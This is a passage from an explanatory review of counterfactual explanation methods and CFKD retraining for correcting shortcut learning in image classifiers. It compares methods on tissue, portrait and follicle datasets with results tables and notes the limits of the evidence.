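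CFKD also needs a way to choose the best retrained model. Validation accuracy is misleading if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues instead use the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which rises as the features the classifier uses to identify the class get closer to the teacher's.

How much retraining on counterfactual edits helps a classifier depends heavily on the explanation method. One classifier, trained on slides of lymph-node tissue in which the hospital's colour cast predicted cancer, had an accuracy of 55.3% before retraining. SCE's edits raised this to 78.7%, ACE's left it at 55.3%, and those of DiME and FastDiME lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

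The most realistic case in the paper comes from a toxicity test in which laboratories count follicles at different stages in rat ovaries. A growing follicle has more layers of cells than a resting one, but it is also usually larger, and the classifier had learned to rely on size. The counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before retraining and the cells inside it afterwards. Average accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. Nobody had deliberately added this shortcut to the data, but the researchers already knew about it from a preliminary analysis.

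### Retraining with pretrained generators

Zeid and Bender used CFKD to test SCE-LITE-HQ on two classifiers with known shortcuts. For the first, they selected tissue slides so that the cancerous samples came from one hospital and the healthy ones from another. For the second, they selected celebrity portraits so that most blond people were women and most dark-haired people were men. They measured the share of the error that retraining removed:

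$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, for example, the gain is 20/40, or 50%. The table also gives the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of successful edits that also flip the prediction of a separate smoothed classifier.

| Method | Tissue: gain | Tissue: non-adversarial | Hair: gain | Hair: non-adversarial |
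|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.0% | 32.8% | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| DiME | −3.8% | 47.8% | 21.7% | 19.5% |
| FastDiME | 16.3% | 36.0% | 13.6% | 68.5% |
| SCE | 22.2% | 95.3% | 15.0% | 98.9% |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 47.9% | 75.8% | 21.6% | 100% |

On tissue images, SCE-LITE-HQ removed more than twice as much of the error as the next method. Zeid and Bender credit its generator, which was trained on more diverse images and so was less likely to have learned the same shortcut. This is plausible because a generator trained on images where cancer mostly appears in one hospital's colours may change the cancer and the colour together, and the teacher would then accept the edit.

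But the size of the lead depends on the set-up. SCE removed 52% of the error in the 2025 experiment on tissue slides, compared with 22.2% here by the same formula. The two experiments used different selections of slides, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show SCE can do much better than it did in this test. The tissue result also came from the specialised generator PathLDM. SCE-LITE-HQ only matched DiME on the portraits, where it used Stable Diffusion 3.

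The hair results also make it doubtful what the gain measures. DiME had the highest gain even though four out of five of its successful edits failed to flip the smoothed classifier. SCE had almost no such failures but a smaller gain. Training on adversarial images may help in some other way, or the differences may be noise. Zeid and Bender don't report repeated runs or the accuracies used to calculate the gains.

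The example pictures are better evidence that SCE-LITE-HQ found the shortcut. To change the classifier's prediction from "blond" to "not blond", it gave blond women masculine features. To change the prediction from "not blond" to "blond", it gave dark-haired men feminine features but left their hair dark. The researchers knew gender was a likely shortcut because they had strengthened the correlation between gender and hair color themselves.

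SCE-LITE-HQ's speed is a practical advantage for retraining, which needs an edit for every training image. On an H100 graphics card, it took 0.66 seconds per portrait, compared with 32.4 for SCE and 27.0 for DiME. At these rates, editing 1,000 portraits takes 11 minutes with SCE-LITE-HQ and nine hours with SCE.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other ways to correct shortcuts. To make the task difficult, they limited most training sets to 800 images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups, such as blond men. In the "two-sided" versions, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the "one-sided" versions, it matched for 98% of the images in one class and 50% in the other. The follicle images kept their natural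 imbalance.

The score is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a rare group counts as much as a common one:

| Images and shortcut | Version | Uncorrected | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | Two-sided | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| | One-sided | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiles, copyright tag | Two-sided | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
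| | One-sided | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | Two-sided | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| | One-sided | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tissue, hospital colour | Two-sided | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| | One-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | Natural | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and second in two. It was the only method that substantially improved the hair classifier. On the one-sided tissue slides, accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD. The best method there, deep feature reweighting, retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

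The comparison is less independent than the title suggests. Bender helped to develop both CFKD and SCE, the method that made the counterfactuals. CFKD's scores are identical to the decimal place in all five settings that this study shares with the 2025 paper, so both papers probably report the same runs. However, the uncorrected follicle classifier scored 65.9% in the earlier paper and 72.5% here, which reduces CFKD's improvement from 18.0 to 11.4 percentage points.

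CFKD's teacher was again an oracle trained on balanced data. In this comparison, the other methods also had extra information, namely which group each image belonged to. The study is good evidence that counterfactuals can help correct shortcuts, but it doesn't test whether Stable Diffusion can make suitable ones, because Delzer and Bender trained CFKD's generator on the same biased images as the classifier.

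### What would a heatmap have shown?

Heatmaps are a cheaper way to look for shortcuts, and sometimes they are enough. Delzer and Bender's heatmaps clearly highlight the copyright tag, and the researchers who first marked the sand neuron as spurious had used heatmaps too. A heatmap works well when the shortcut has its own place in the picture. It is much less informative about a property such as colour or size:

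| Find | What a heatmap could mark | What it would leave unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Young eagles | The head | The missing white feathers |
| Painted spoons | The spoon | The paint |
| Robust and standard transformers | The object | Smooth surfaces or rich texture |
| Tissue slides | Much of the tissue | The hospital's colour cast |
| Follicles | The follicle | Its size |
| Blond hair at high resolution | The eyes | Their blue colour |

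Delzer and Bender's study includes a practical test of this limitation. The other correction methods need to know which images contain the shortcut, so the researchers tried to identify them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. Even after extensive tuning, they got usable groups in only five of the nine settings. The method worked best for the synthetic squares. In the hair task it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender, and in one tissue task it picked out a black bar on a few slides instead of the hospital's colours. The tiny groups were probably part of the problem, but the location of highlighted pixels also can't distinguish a colour cast from the cells, because both cover the same pixels.

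A counterfactual can show a change of colour directly, but that change also needs checking. Zeid and Bender say that the changed eye colour in SCE-LITE-HQ's high-resolution portrait reveals a shortcut, because blue eyes and blond hair often occur together. But Stable Diffusion 3 could have learned the same association and changed the eyes to match the hair. To test this, one could recolour only the eyes in real portraits and measure how much the classifier's confidence in "blond" changes.
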